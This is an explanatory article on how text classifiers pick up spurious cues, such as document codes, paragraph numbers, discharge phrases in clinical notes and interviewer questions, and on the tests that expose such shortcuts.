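| Linear classifier | Word frequencies | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.8% |

Donut's 11-point loss was unusually large. Most other models lost one to five points and recovered much of that when trained on pages without codes. As a control, the researchers tested several models that had never trained on this collection. Most became slightly more accurate without the codes, so removing them hadn't made the pages harder to classify in general. The main exception was folder covers, where the code can be one of the few marks on the page.

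The models used the codes mainly to reproduce questionable labels. Larson and Leach checked the whole collection and judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. On 3,553 test pages that they couldn't confidently assign to a single category, removing the codes lowered the image models' accuracy by 11.6 to 18.3 points. On the other test pages, accuracy fell by only 2.2 to 3.6 points. After they retrained the models on corrected labels, removing the codes lowered overall accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

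This could also happen in document review. Suppose one lawyer labels a batch of consecutively numbered files too generously. A classifier given the file numbers could learn to repeat that lawyer's mistakes, and a test on other files from the same batch would count those mistakes as correct.

Larson and Leach report that Saifullah and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that explanation methods often marked the codes as highly relevant for classifiers trained on these two collections, but hadn't investigated further. This was a useful lead, but measuring how much the models depended on the codes required removing the codes.

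Removing a cue from the training data doesn't always help with new documents. On 1,002 documents from other sources, none of which had such codes, image models trained on corrected labels did 1.4 to 3.3 points worse when their training pages also had no codes. Correcting the labels raised the image models' accuracy on these documents by 10.0 to 15.7 points.

The models in these tests classified documents by type, not by whether they were responsive or privileged. Lawyers usually add Bates numbers when they hand documents over, so the numbers may be missing in a first review. They could matter when a team reviews documents from an earlier case or from the other side.

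### The European Court of Human Rights

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found several spurious cues in a collection of about 11,000 court cases and tried to stop models from using them. The models read the facts section of a judgment and predict whether the court found a violation of human rights, which is a different task from sorting a company's files for litigation.

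Court staff write the facts section during the proceedings and finalise it only after the court has decided, so the text can contain traces of the outcome. The dataset made this worse by labelling inadmissible cases "no violation", although the court rejects such cases for formal reasons without examining whether a violation occurred. For example, the applicant may have missed a deadline or not first tried the remedies available in their own country.

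| Training cases | Violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average number of the first numbered paragraph | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |

Almost all inadmissible cases began with the same stock sentence, which gave the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In admissible cases, this information was in a separate procedure section, which the dataset left out. That section came before the facts, so the paragraph numbers in the facts section started higher. A classifier could therefore recognise most of the "no violation" cases by their format. Checking only for the word "represented" would classify about three-quarters of the training cases correctly.

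The researchers trained a neural network based on LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text. They measured its performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. The network scored 81.2, but when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same network scored 51.2, barely more than the 50 or less expected from coin tosses.

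The fall shows that the network depended heavily on the paragraph numbers, but it may also have learned from the rest of the text. Some inadmissible cases are so short that they contain no paragraph numbers, so the network may have treated missing numbers as a sign of "no violation". Removing the numbers could then have pushed its predictions towards that label, even where the rest of the text indicated a violation.

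A network trained without paragraph numbers scored 82.7, slightly higher than the original, but it was still sensitive to other cues. T.Y.S.S and colleagues found that inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction, though they don't report how often this happened.

### How the researchers found the cues

The researchers found these cues by analysing the dataset, training very simple models and consulting an expert on the court. They compared the two classes by length, paragraph numbers and the country the complaint was against. To find suspicious words, they trained small decision trees that made predictions by checking for a few words in sequence. They noted the words a tree used, removed them from the data and trained another tree, which had to rely on other words. After several rounds, they had a list of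 predictive words.

They filtered out very rare words with a measure called local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(t,y) = p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

The logarithm is large if word $t$ is much more common in cases with label $y$ than in general. Multiplying it by $p(t,y)$, how often the word and the label occur together, gives common words more weight. This avoids chance patterns but can exclude a rare, reliable cue. In the constructed email example, the "withheld" stamp would score 0.014 and the footer 0.26.

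The expert then decided which words on the list were legally relevant. For the task of predicting violations, she marked "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph" as spurious. This took much less work than marking the relevant passages in thousands of cases.

In the network trained without paragraph numbers, many of the words with high integrated-gradients scores were also words that the decision trees had used. But highlighting "represented" wouldn't have explained the error. A reader might reasonably think that having a lawyer affects the outcome of a case, and would need to know how the court arranges its documents to understand why the word predicted "no violation".

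The network's scores were also higher for words at the beginning of sentences. T.Y.S.S and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was counting sentences to estimate the length of the text. That is plausible because they already knew length correlated with the outcome, but the highlights alone don't establish it.

### Correcting the model

The researchers removed paragraph numbers from the texts before training and used adversarial training to reduce the influence of the other cues. The main network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the outcome from that list. Additional small networks, called discriminators, try to work out from the same list whether a spurious word is present, how long the text is, or which country the case is against. Training rewards the main network for helping the classifier and penalises it for helping the discriminators:

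$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_c}\;\Big[L\big(C(F(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L\big(D_k(F(x)),\,y_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $F$ is the main network, $C$ is the classifier, and $\theta_f$ and $\theta_c$ are their adjustable numbers. $D_k$ is the discriminator for cue $k$, $y$ is the outcome, $y_k$ is the value of the cue, and $L$ is the loss. $\lambda_k$ controls how strongly training discourages $F$ from keeping information about cue $k$. The discriminators are trained at the same time to detect the cues.

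To see whether this helped, the expert took 50 cases, half of them from the test set, and marked the paragraphs she thought indicated a violation. The researchers calculated integrated gradients for each word and combined them into a score for each paragraph. If the expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, for example, they checked how many of those were among the model's five highest-scoring paragraphs. The table gives the results for the test set.

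| Model | Match with the expert's paragraphs | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 28.2% | – |
| Original network | 29.7% | 81.2 |
| Without paragraph numbers | 31.5% | 82.7 |
| Also corrected for country | 33.4% | 81.2 |
| Also corrected for length | 33.6% | 82.0 |
| Also corrected for spurious words | 33.8% | 82.0 |
| All corrections | 34.5% | 81.5 |

The original network matched the expert barely more often than a random ranking did. The standard errors are about three percentage points, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A poor match is unsurprising if the network relied on paragraph numbers, because almost every paragraph is numbered.

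Making all the corrections improved the match by about three points over removing only the paragraph numbers. The improvement was statistically significant in the test set ($p = 0.013$), but not in the other 25 cases ($p = 0.164$). Macro-F1 hardly changed, so anyone looking only at predictive performance would have seen no reason to prefer the corrected model.

Even then, about two-thirds of the model's highest-scoring paragraphs weren't among the expert's choices. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that the model had switched to other spurious cues. But integrated gradients may also have described the model inaccurately, and another expert might have chosen different paragraphs. The researchers didn't measure agreement between experts.

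A later collection of the court's cases contains only admissible ones, so a model can't use the stock sentence to tell admissible cases from inadmissible ones. The researchers also tested their method on this collection, with tasks such as predicting which rights the applicant said the state had violated. The decision trees were less useful here because so many words relate to a case's subject. When the researchers removed some of these words, the trees used others and remained nearly as accurate.

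The expert's decisions were also more debatable in this collection. She counted a word as relevant only if it could be part of a legal argument on its own, so she marked "religious" as spurious but "freedom" as relevant. For the task of predicting which rights the court would find violated, she also marked "arrested" and "detained" as spurious. But whether the police arrested someone matters in a case about the right to liberty, so discouraging the model from using these words may also have removed valid evidence.

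## What has happened with medical records?

A word such as "arrested" can be good evidence for one legal question but a poor basis for answering another, and medical records contain many words like this. A surgeon who writes "home tomorrow" has already made a judgement about the patient, and a model can predict discharges well just by repeating that judgement.

### Why clinical notes are full of cues

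Doctors and nurses copy much of the text in medical records from earlier notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier notes. About half of the duplication came from the same author and half from someone else. A phrase that one doctor wrote on Monday can therefore appear in a colleague's note on Friday.

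Templates produced 55.9% of the text in outpatient notes from 2018, and note writers typed only 29.4% directly, according to *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*. Notes by doctors in training had even less new text, with 16% new, 50% copied and 34% from templates, according to *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*. A template can reveal which department wrote a note, and departments treat different patients.

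A model can also use a doctor's writing style as a cue. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who writes long-winded notes and sees an unusually large number of severely depressed patients. A model could learn to associate the style with depression. It would do well on further notes by that doctor but might miss depression when another doctor describes it briefly. Because the style runs through the whole note, no single word would stand out in a display of feature importance.

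Many notes also record a decision already made. The template in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* has a fixed heading, "Disposition", for the plan after the hospital stay. Feder and colleagues describe a classifier used to decide whether a psychiatric patient should stay in hospital, based on a note that the doctor wrote after deciding what to recommend. The patient's illness influences the recommendation, which influences the text, so it is very hard to tell whether the classifier relies on signs of the illness or on the doctor's recommendation.

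### Predicting who goes home the next day

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, found this problem in notes on planned spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 stays at one academic medical centre. The patient went home the day after the operation in 438 of these stays and stayed longer in the other 1,518. The model had to use the notes to tell the two groups apart.

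The researchers filtered the notes by time to keep out information about the discharge. For patients discharged the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they excluded notes written on the day before discharge or later. They then fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for clinical text, and calculated SHAP values for the words in the training notes.

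Even after the filtering, the words with the highest scores consistently included "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and expressions of time indicating that the patient would leave soon. A surgeon may write "anticipate discharge tomorrow" on the day of the operation, so the note passes a filter based on dates even though it contains the discharge plan.

The filter may even have strengthened the cue. If a patient goes home on the fourth day after surgery, a doctor would most likely write "home tomorrow" on the third day, and the filter removes that day's notes. For a patient who leaves after one night, the filter keeps the notes in which the phrase would appear. The phrase would then be a better predictor in this dataset than on a ward. However, the paper also describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only. If that is correct, the filter would affect both groups alike.

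Cho and colleagues next masked the suspicious words in the training notes, replacing them with a neutral placeholder. They masked a word only if its average absolute SHAP value was among the highest and it was on their list of discharge-related terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They then retrained the same model on the masked notes and tested it on unmasked notes.

The table compares the two versions with some of the other models in the study. Recall is the share of next-day discharges that a model found, and precision is the share of its "next day" predictions that were right.

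| Model | Input | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT, original | Notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| BioClinicalBERT, retrained | Notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Logistic regression | Word frequencies | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.112 |
| Logistic regression | Coded data | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.061 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | Coded data | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

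The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $y_i = 1$ for a next-day discharge and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A prediction of 90% for a patient who stays adds 0.81 to the sum, while a prediction of 60% adds 0.36, so confident mistakes raise the score more. The score fell from 0.093 to 0.071 after retraining. Cho and colleagues conclude from this and their calibration curves that the retrained model is better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities are closer to how often patients went home.

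After retraining, the model's AUROC fell slightly, so it was no better at telling the two groups apart. It also flagged fewer patients. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the original model correctly flagged 68 and wrongly flagged about 43 others, while the retrained model correctly flagged 57 and wrongly flagged about 29. A small loss is expected after weakening an invalid cue, but the study gives no margins of error, so the change in AUROC could be due to chance.

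The placeholder could also explain the model's greater caution. It replaced discharge words in the training notes, so it carried much the same information, and the model could have learned to treat it as a sign of discharge. The test notes contained no placeholders, so that rule would never have applied and the model would have flagged fewer patients. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that placeholders can become a signal and that they didn't compare their results with those from masking random words.

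The procedure could flag only words that were already on the list of suspect words. A heading from one surgeon's template might have had a high SHAP value, but it would have stayed in the notes because nobody had thought to list it. The scores did show that the model still relied on the listed words after the filtering, but they did not reveal a cue that the researchers hadn't anticipated.

Masking single words also leaves much of the meaning intact. In the researchers' example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow". A reader can still guess the plan, and a language model may too.

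It is also unclear whether all of these words are a bad basis for the prediction. Cho and colleagues concede that some of the language may be legitimate clinical planning, which their method doesn't separate from leakage. The surgeon's plan is excellent evidence for a bed manager who wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow, but a model that repeats the plan is useless to a surgical team that wants an independent opinion on whether a patient is ready to leave. The word "tomorrow" would have the same SHAP value for both uses.

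A hospital might not need the notes for this task. LightGBM, which used coded data such as procedures, diagnoses and patient characteristics, did better than both versions of the text model on every measure except recall, on which the original text model did best. LightGBM's SHAP values were highest for procedure codes and demographic variables. This seems reasonable, because the type of operation strongly affects how long a patient stays.

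### A stock phrase in X-ray reports

A list of suspected cues is of little help if the cue is an ordinary phrase. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) developed BEE, a method that searches a classifier's weights for such phrases. They tested it on written chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public medical dataset. The classifier decided whether a report described a disease ("finding") or not ("no finding").

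The method starts with a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The classifier is a single linear layer on top, with one list of weights per class. Each list starts out as the embedding of the class name and shifts during training towards whatever helps to predict the label. Because weights and phrases are now lists of the same kind, one can measure how close they are. For class $k$ and phrase $i$, the score is

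$$s_{k,i} = w_k \cdot c_i - \min_{k'}\, (w_{k'} \cdot c_i)$$

where $w_k$ contains the weights of the class and $c_i$ is the embedding of the phrase. With two classes, a positive score for "no finding" simply measures how much closer the phrase is to "no finding" than to "finding".

A program collects candidate phrases from the training texts. A language model and a dictionary database then remove phrases related to the meaning of a class. The method ranks the remaining phrases and reports the highest-scoring ones as spurious.

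The phrases associated with "no finding" included "chest examination" and "chest radiograph", because training reports of disease named the disease, while normal ones often stated that the examination showed no problems. The researchers then wrote a sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease, and the classifier labelled it "no finding".

This sentence was a hard test because it contained both phrases and named no particular disease. To measure the usual effect, Păduraru and colleagues added "chest examination" to every report, which doesn't change the correct label. Recall rose by 2.1% for "no finding" and fell by 2.2% for "finding". The phrase therefore rarely changes the prediction, but the errors it causes are dangerous because they make sick patients look healthy. Adding a neutral phrase would be a useful comparison, since any addition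 might shift some predictions.

BEE doesn't need a test set that contains the model's mistakes. In a collection of photographs, it linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". The researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl with firemen, and an image classifier recognised the bird in 5.3% of them, compared with 100% of pictures without the firemen. It labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck", although no truck was present.

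But the judgement that a phrase is spurious comes from the filter, not the score, and the filter can be wrong. When the researchers applied BEE to online comments, the phrases it reported as spurious signs of an offensive comment included "troll" and "hate", which many people would consider valid evidence. In an X-ray report, a faulty filter could lead a developer to suppress the name of a symptom.

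### The interviewer's questions

Sometimes the cue comes from a different speaker. DAIC-WOZ is a widely used collection of 189 interviews for training models to detect depression. The questions are asked by Ellie, an animated figure controlled by a person in another room who chooses from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from a questionnaire participants fill in about their own symptoms, so they are screening results rather than diagnoses, as *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out.

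Several research groups had reported better results after adding Ellie's questions to the participants' answers, and argued that the questions supply useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions gave the models a shortcut. They trained a Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, and a graph network, which learns from how words are distributed across interviews and ignores their order. One version of each model was given only the participant's words, and another only Ellie's.

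On the 35 evaluation interviews, the Longformer had an average F1 score of 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 and 0.88. Both models could therefore identify depressed participants at least as well from Ellie's words alone as from the participants' own.

The graph network also assigns each word a probability of indicating depression. Burdisso and colleagues plotted where the words that pointed to depression occurred in each interview. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but Ellie's were concentrated in a short stretch after the middle, where she asked about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained only on the second half of Ellie's side scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview, while one trained only on the first half scored 0.60.

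In one interview, the network relied on four of Ellie's questions, including whether the participant still went to therapy and why they had stopped. It did not use her question about whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. She could ask anyone that question, but she asked the follow-up questions only after a "yes", so the model could infer the answer from what she asked next.

A history of therapy is relevant to depression, so this cue carries some information. But the models were meant to detect depression from how people speak, and they largely reflect decisions by the person who operated Ellie. With another interviewer or a different script, the follow-up questions might be absent or mean something else.

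Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison with two more collections. E-DAIC uses a fully automatic version of Ellie, and ANDROIDS consists of Italian interviews in which human interviewers say as little as possible. The table shows average F1 scores on the same data the researchers used to choose the best settings.

| Interviews | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
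|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | Graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The small differences in score mean little, because only 12 of the 35 people in the DAIC-WOZ evaluation set were depressed, and the Longformer's score for Ellie's words was 0.73 here but 0.84 two years earlier on the same interviews. The 0.98 for the Italian interviews is much harder to dismiss. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week in those interviews.

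Results on separate test interviews were mixed. On E-DAIC, the Longformer scored 0.56 using the interviewer's words and 0.40 using the participants' words. On DAIC-WOZ, it scored 0.53 using the interviewer's words and 0.68 using the participants' words. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that takes context into account may sometimes rely less on the questions. Their results show that interviewers' questions can carry a great deal of information about the label, but not that they always carry more than the answers.

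### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known medical case, researchers in the mid-1990s trained several models on a table of patient data to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules had produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule reflected a real pattern in the data.

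When the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the pattern, the doctors thought it was probably real (Caruana, 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*). People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care. This treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Sending them home because of the pattern would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

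The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know of. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

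Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a model that is nearly as easy to read but more flexible. For a probability of death $p$, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured map for a pair of features. The model has only 46 features and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look through all of it. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

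The asthma pattern was visible at once. Similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, which the rule-learning program had missed in the 1990s, were visible too. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and intensive treatment explains these patterns as well, and suggest deleting or redrawing the curves if further investigation confirms this.

Caruana advises against removing such variables from the data before training. He doesn't explain why in detail, but the list of features suggests a reason. It includes wheezing, so a model without the asthma variable could learn much of the same pattern from wheezing instead. If the asthma variable stays in, the model can assign the effect to asthma, and an expert can then correct it.

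He also stresses that the pattern is wrong only for some purposes. An insurer estimating how many patients will die under normal care should take the lower risk into account, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

### What made each fault visible

The table shows what drew attention to the fault in each of these four cases, and how an ordinary importance display might have looked. Nobody found any of the faults by reading highlights on a single record.

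| Case | What pointed to the fault | Possible appearance in a display |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | SHAP values combined with a list of suspect words | "Discharge" in bright colour, as either leakage or a valid plan |
| X-ray reports | Comparison of phrases with the classifier's weights | Some colour on a routine phrase |
| Depression interviews | Separate models for each speaker, and a plot of where the words occurred | "Therapy" in bright colour, a sensible topic |
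| Pneumonia | A readable rule, and doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma | Asthma high on the list, as doctors would expect |

The error in the pneumonia case was the direction of asthma's effect. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so a bar chart of average absolute scores that ranked it highly would have reassured them. The chart could have alerted them only if it had also shown whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. The rule looked wrong even to people without medical training because it gave the direction in plain words.

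Readable models have an advantage here, but it is harder to use with text. A doctor can check 56 curves and maps, but a classifier based on word frequencies may have tens of thousands of weights, most of which mean little without the sentences the words came from. Even in the pneumonia data, the readable rules exposed one dangerous pattern but not others.

Knowing how the records were produced was just as important. The doctors could explain the asthma rule because they knew which patients went to intensive care, and Burdisso and colleagues could interpret the questions about therapy because they knew when Ellie asked them.

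### Language models that read patient records

Large language models make similar mistakes. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested models that extract information about patients' lives, such as drug use, from clinical notes. When a note mentioned alcohol or smoking, the models were more likely to falsely report drug use. Smoking and drug use may well go together in the population, but the models were supposed to report only what was written about each patient. Several versions of Llama, Qwen and a model adapted to medicine all made this error. Step-by-step reasoning, explicit warnings and additional examples reduced the false reports but didn't eliminate them. The rate of false reports also differed between men and women.

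An explanation can highlight a relevant word even when the model uses that word badly. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* (2025) used a version of Longformer for clinical text to detect whether a patient's cancer had progressed. The most influential word in the sample records was "progression". In one record, deleting the word near the beginning lowered the predicted probability from above 0.99 to below 0.01. In another, deleting the first two mentions lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.08, although four mentions remained later in the record.

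Adding the word "progression" to the first sentence of eight other records raised their probabilities to between 0.57 and 0.99. A doctor who saw "progression" highlighted would probably approve. But the highlight wouldn't show that the model depends heavily on the word's position, or whether the model can tell "progression" from "no progression".

Leakage can also happen outside the record being checked. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used language models to measure how far doctors and families make decisions together in consultations about children. The prompts included examples with the correct scores. Two of the 19 patients had two recordings each, and for 3 of the 21 recordings, the prompt contained an example from the same patient. Highlights on the transcript under test can't reveal this, because the leak is in the choice of examples.

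Researchers still sometimes treat sensible highlights as evidence that a model isn't using a shortcut. In *Enhancing diabetes risk stratification through natural language processing* (2026), the phrases associated with high risk concerned diet, stress and a lack of exercise. The paper takes this as a sign that the model captures clinically meaningful signals rather than spurious correlations, though it adds that extracting phrases may not be enough to understand the model. However, a doctor may ask about diet mainly when they already think a patient is at risk. The model could then be responding to the doctor's suspicion, as with Ellie's questions.

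### What clinicians think of word highlights

Developers have long hoped doctors would use highlights to check predictions. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018) suggested that clinicians could use them to judge whether a prediction rested on credible facts, but called for research on whether this works. The review *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* (2023) likewise describes highlighted notes as an initial "sense check".

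Clinicians don't seem to find feature-importance explanations easy to use. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads interview transcripts and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. They showed 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants seven ways of presenting its SHAP values, and asked them to rate each from 1 ("not interpretable") to 5 ("very interpretable").

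| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted words in the text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Short written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a written summary | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred formats that group the words into symptoms or sentences. This fits the way they work, since the interview covers 15 groups of symptoms. Grouping also helps with the problem that SHAP divides credit among many words.

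However, the questionnaire asked which format people found understandable, not whether they could find a fault. The preferred formats might make some faults harder to see. A language model writes the summaries as clinical descriptions of a symptom, so they are likely to sound like good reasons for the score, whichever words raised it. In an automatic check, 6.76% of the statements in the summaries contradicted the source text. The system's input includes the interviewer's questions as well as the answers, so follow-up questions could influence it as they did in the depression interviews. A summary describing the patient's feelings of guilt would not reveal that influence.

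*Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (2018) came closer to testing validity by having clinicians rate a model's most important phrases from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator of it). Such ratings can expose a phrase that has nothing to do with medicine. But the clinicians saw the phrases without the surrounding text, and on such a scale "asthma" would probably score well as a risk factor for pneumonia, even if the model had learned that it protects patients.

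## Which tests do expose the error?

To show that a model is wrong to rely on a feature, someone has to establish that the prediction depends on the feature and that it shouldn't. Experiments on the model can establish the dependence, but judging whether it is a mistake requires knowing the task and where the data came from. Clinicians' ratings of highlighted words aren't enough to establish both.

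### Edit the cue and watch the prediction

A counterfactual test involves changing a feature of the input while keeping everything that determines the correct answer, then running the model again. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the model relies on the email footer. They choose a lunch invitation with neither footer nor request, which the model gives a 2.7% probability of being privileged. When they add the footer, the probability rises to 69.2% and the label changes to privileged, even though a footer doesn't make a lunch invitation privileged.

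Deleting the footer from the 500 emails that have it changes the model's label for all of them. Deleting the request from the 500 emails that contain one lowers the model's probability for each email by 28.1 points but changes no labels.

The arithmetic is the same as for occlusion, but the reviewer also knows that the footer has no effect on an email's legal status, so the prediction shouldn't have changed. But an email may stop being privileged without the request for advice, so a drop of 28.1 points may be right when the request is removed.

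Even this knowledge doesn't always show whether the model is making an error. At the second company described earlier, lawyers add the footer by hand, so it is reasonable evidence of legal status. Yet deleting it also reverses the prediction without changing that status. Similarly, a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, although erasing the reading doesn't cure the patient.

For a fixed phrase, the test takes one extra run of the model per email. Its main limitation is that someone must already suspect the cue. They must also remove the whole cue, not just single words.

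### Compare errors where cue and label disagree

Without editing the emails, a reviewer can also look at the exceptions, where the cue points to the wrong label. Of the 500 emails that aren't privileged, the model mislabels all 50 that have a footer and none of the 450 that don't. Among the same 500 emails, it mislabels 10 of the 100 that contain a request and 40 of the 400 that don't, or 10% of each group, so the reviewer can identify the footer as the problem.

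It also makes the request look irrelevant, because a label changes only when the probability crosses the 50% cut-off. The average probability of privilege is 37% for the non-privileged emails with a request and 9% for those without, so probabilities are worth comparing as well as labels.

This test uses real documents and avoids awkward edits, but it needs correct labels and enough exceptions. The "withheld" stamp never appears on a non-privileged email, so there are no exceptions to test. In MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset introduced earlier, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. It got 62% of these right, versus about 85% overall, but the test data contained only 87 of them.

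The exceptions may also differ from other documents in ways besides the cue. Non-privileged emails with a footer come from certain departments, which might write more about contracts and disputes. A high error rate could then be due to that vocabulary rather than the footer.

### Test on data from another source

New data can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, if the cue no longer correlates with the label in that data. HANS, a test set for the same task as MNLI, contains many sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other will get such pairs wrong.

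In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT models trained on MNLI correctly classified an average of only 9.5% of the pairs of this type, where the second sentence does not follow from the first, over three training runs. When the second sentence did follow, they were right more than 97% of the time. The 9.5% figure also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so a developer can't learn much about one trained model by testing another.

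A test on data from a new source can miss the error if that data was made in a similar way to the training data, because the two can share the same cues. The same BERT models scored 80% on SNLI, another dataset of sentences written by crowd workers, only about five points below their MNLI result. Similarly, a test at a new client would show nothing wrong if the client's mail program added footers to the same departments' emails.

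External tests require newly labelled data, and accuracy can fall for many reasons, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or a different mix of patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can reveal worse results for some groups without showing where in the image the cue is. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that a model can rely on a watermark while its accuracy on other data hardly changes, so an external test can also miss the cue.

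### UNMASK: from candidate cues to verified use

Editing inputs and comparing exceptions both require a specific cue to test. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search for such cues and then tests whether a model uses the ones it finds.

GPT-4o reads 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI in small batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns. For each pattern, it writes a one-line program that returns true or false for any pair. One such program checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, looks for faulty programs, and GPT-4o rewrites them. Of 625 candidate programs, 172 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

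Next, a program counts how often each rule and each label occur together. It keeps a rule only if the odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the association with the label is statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. The rule must meet both criteria in 70% of the data and again in the remaining 30%. Further filters and a score that combines strength, frequency and precision reduce the list to ten rules.

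For each rule, the researchers then checked whether the model predicted the associated label unusually often when the cue was present but that label was wrong. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten rules.

Finally, GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs so that a rule no longer applied but the relationship between the sentences stayed the same. The rule itself verified the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged the relationship without seeing the original label. For $n$ accepted edits, the average change in the probability of the associated label $y_k$ is

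$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[p_\theta\big(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{edited}}\big) - p_\theta\big(y_k \mid x_j\big)\Big]$$

The researchers considered a cue confirmed if removing it lowered this probability by more than three points on average and the drop was statistically significant ($p < 0.01$). The verdicts were the same in all three training runs. The changes in the table appear to be for BERT.

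| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all different words | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
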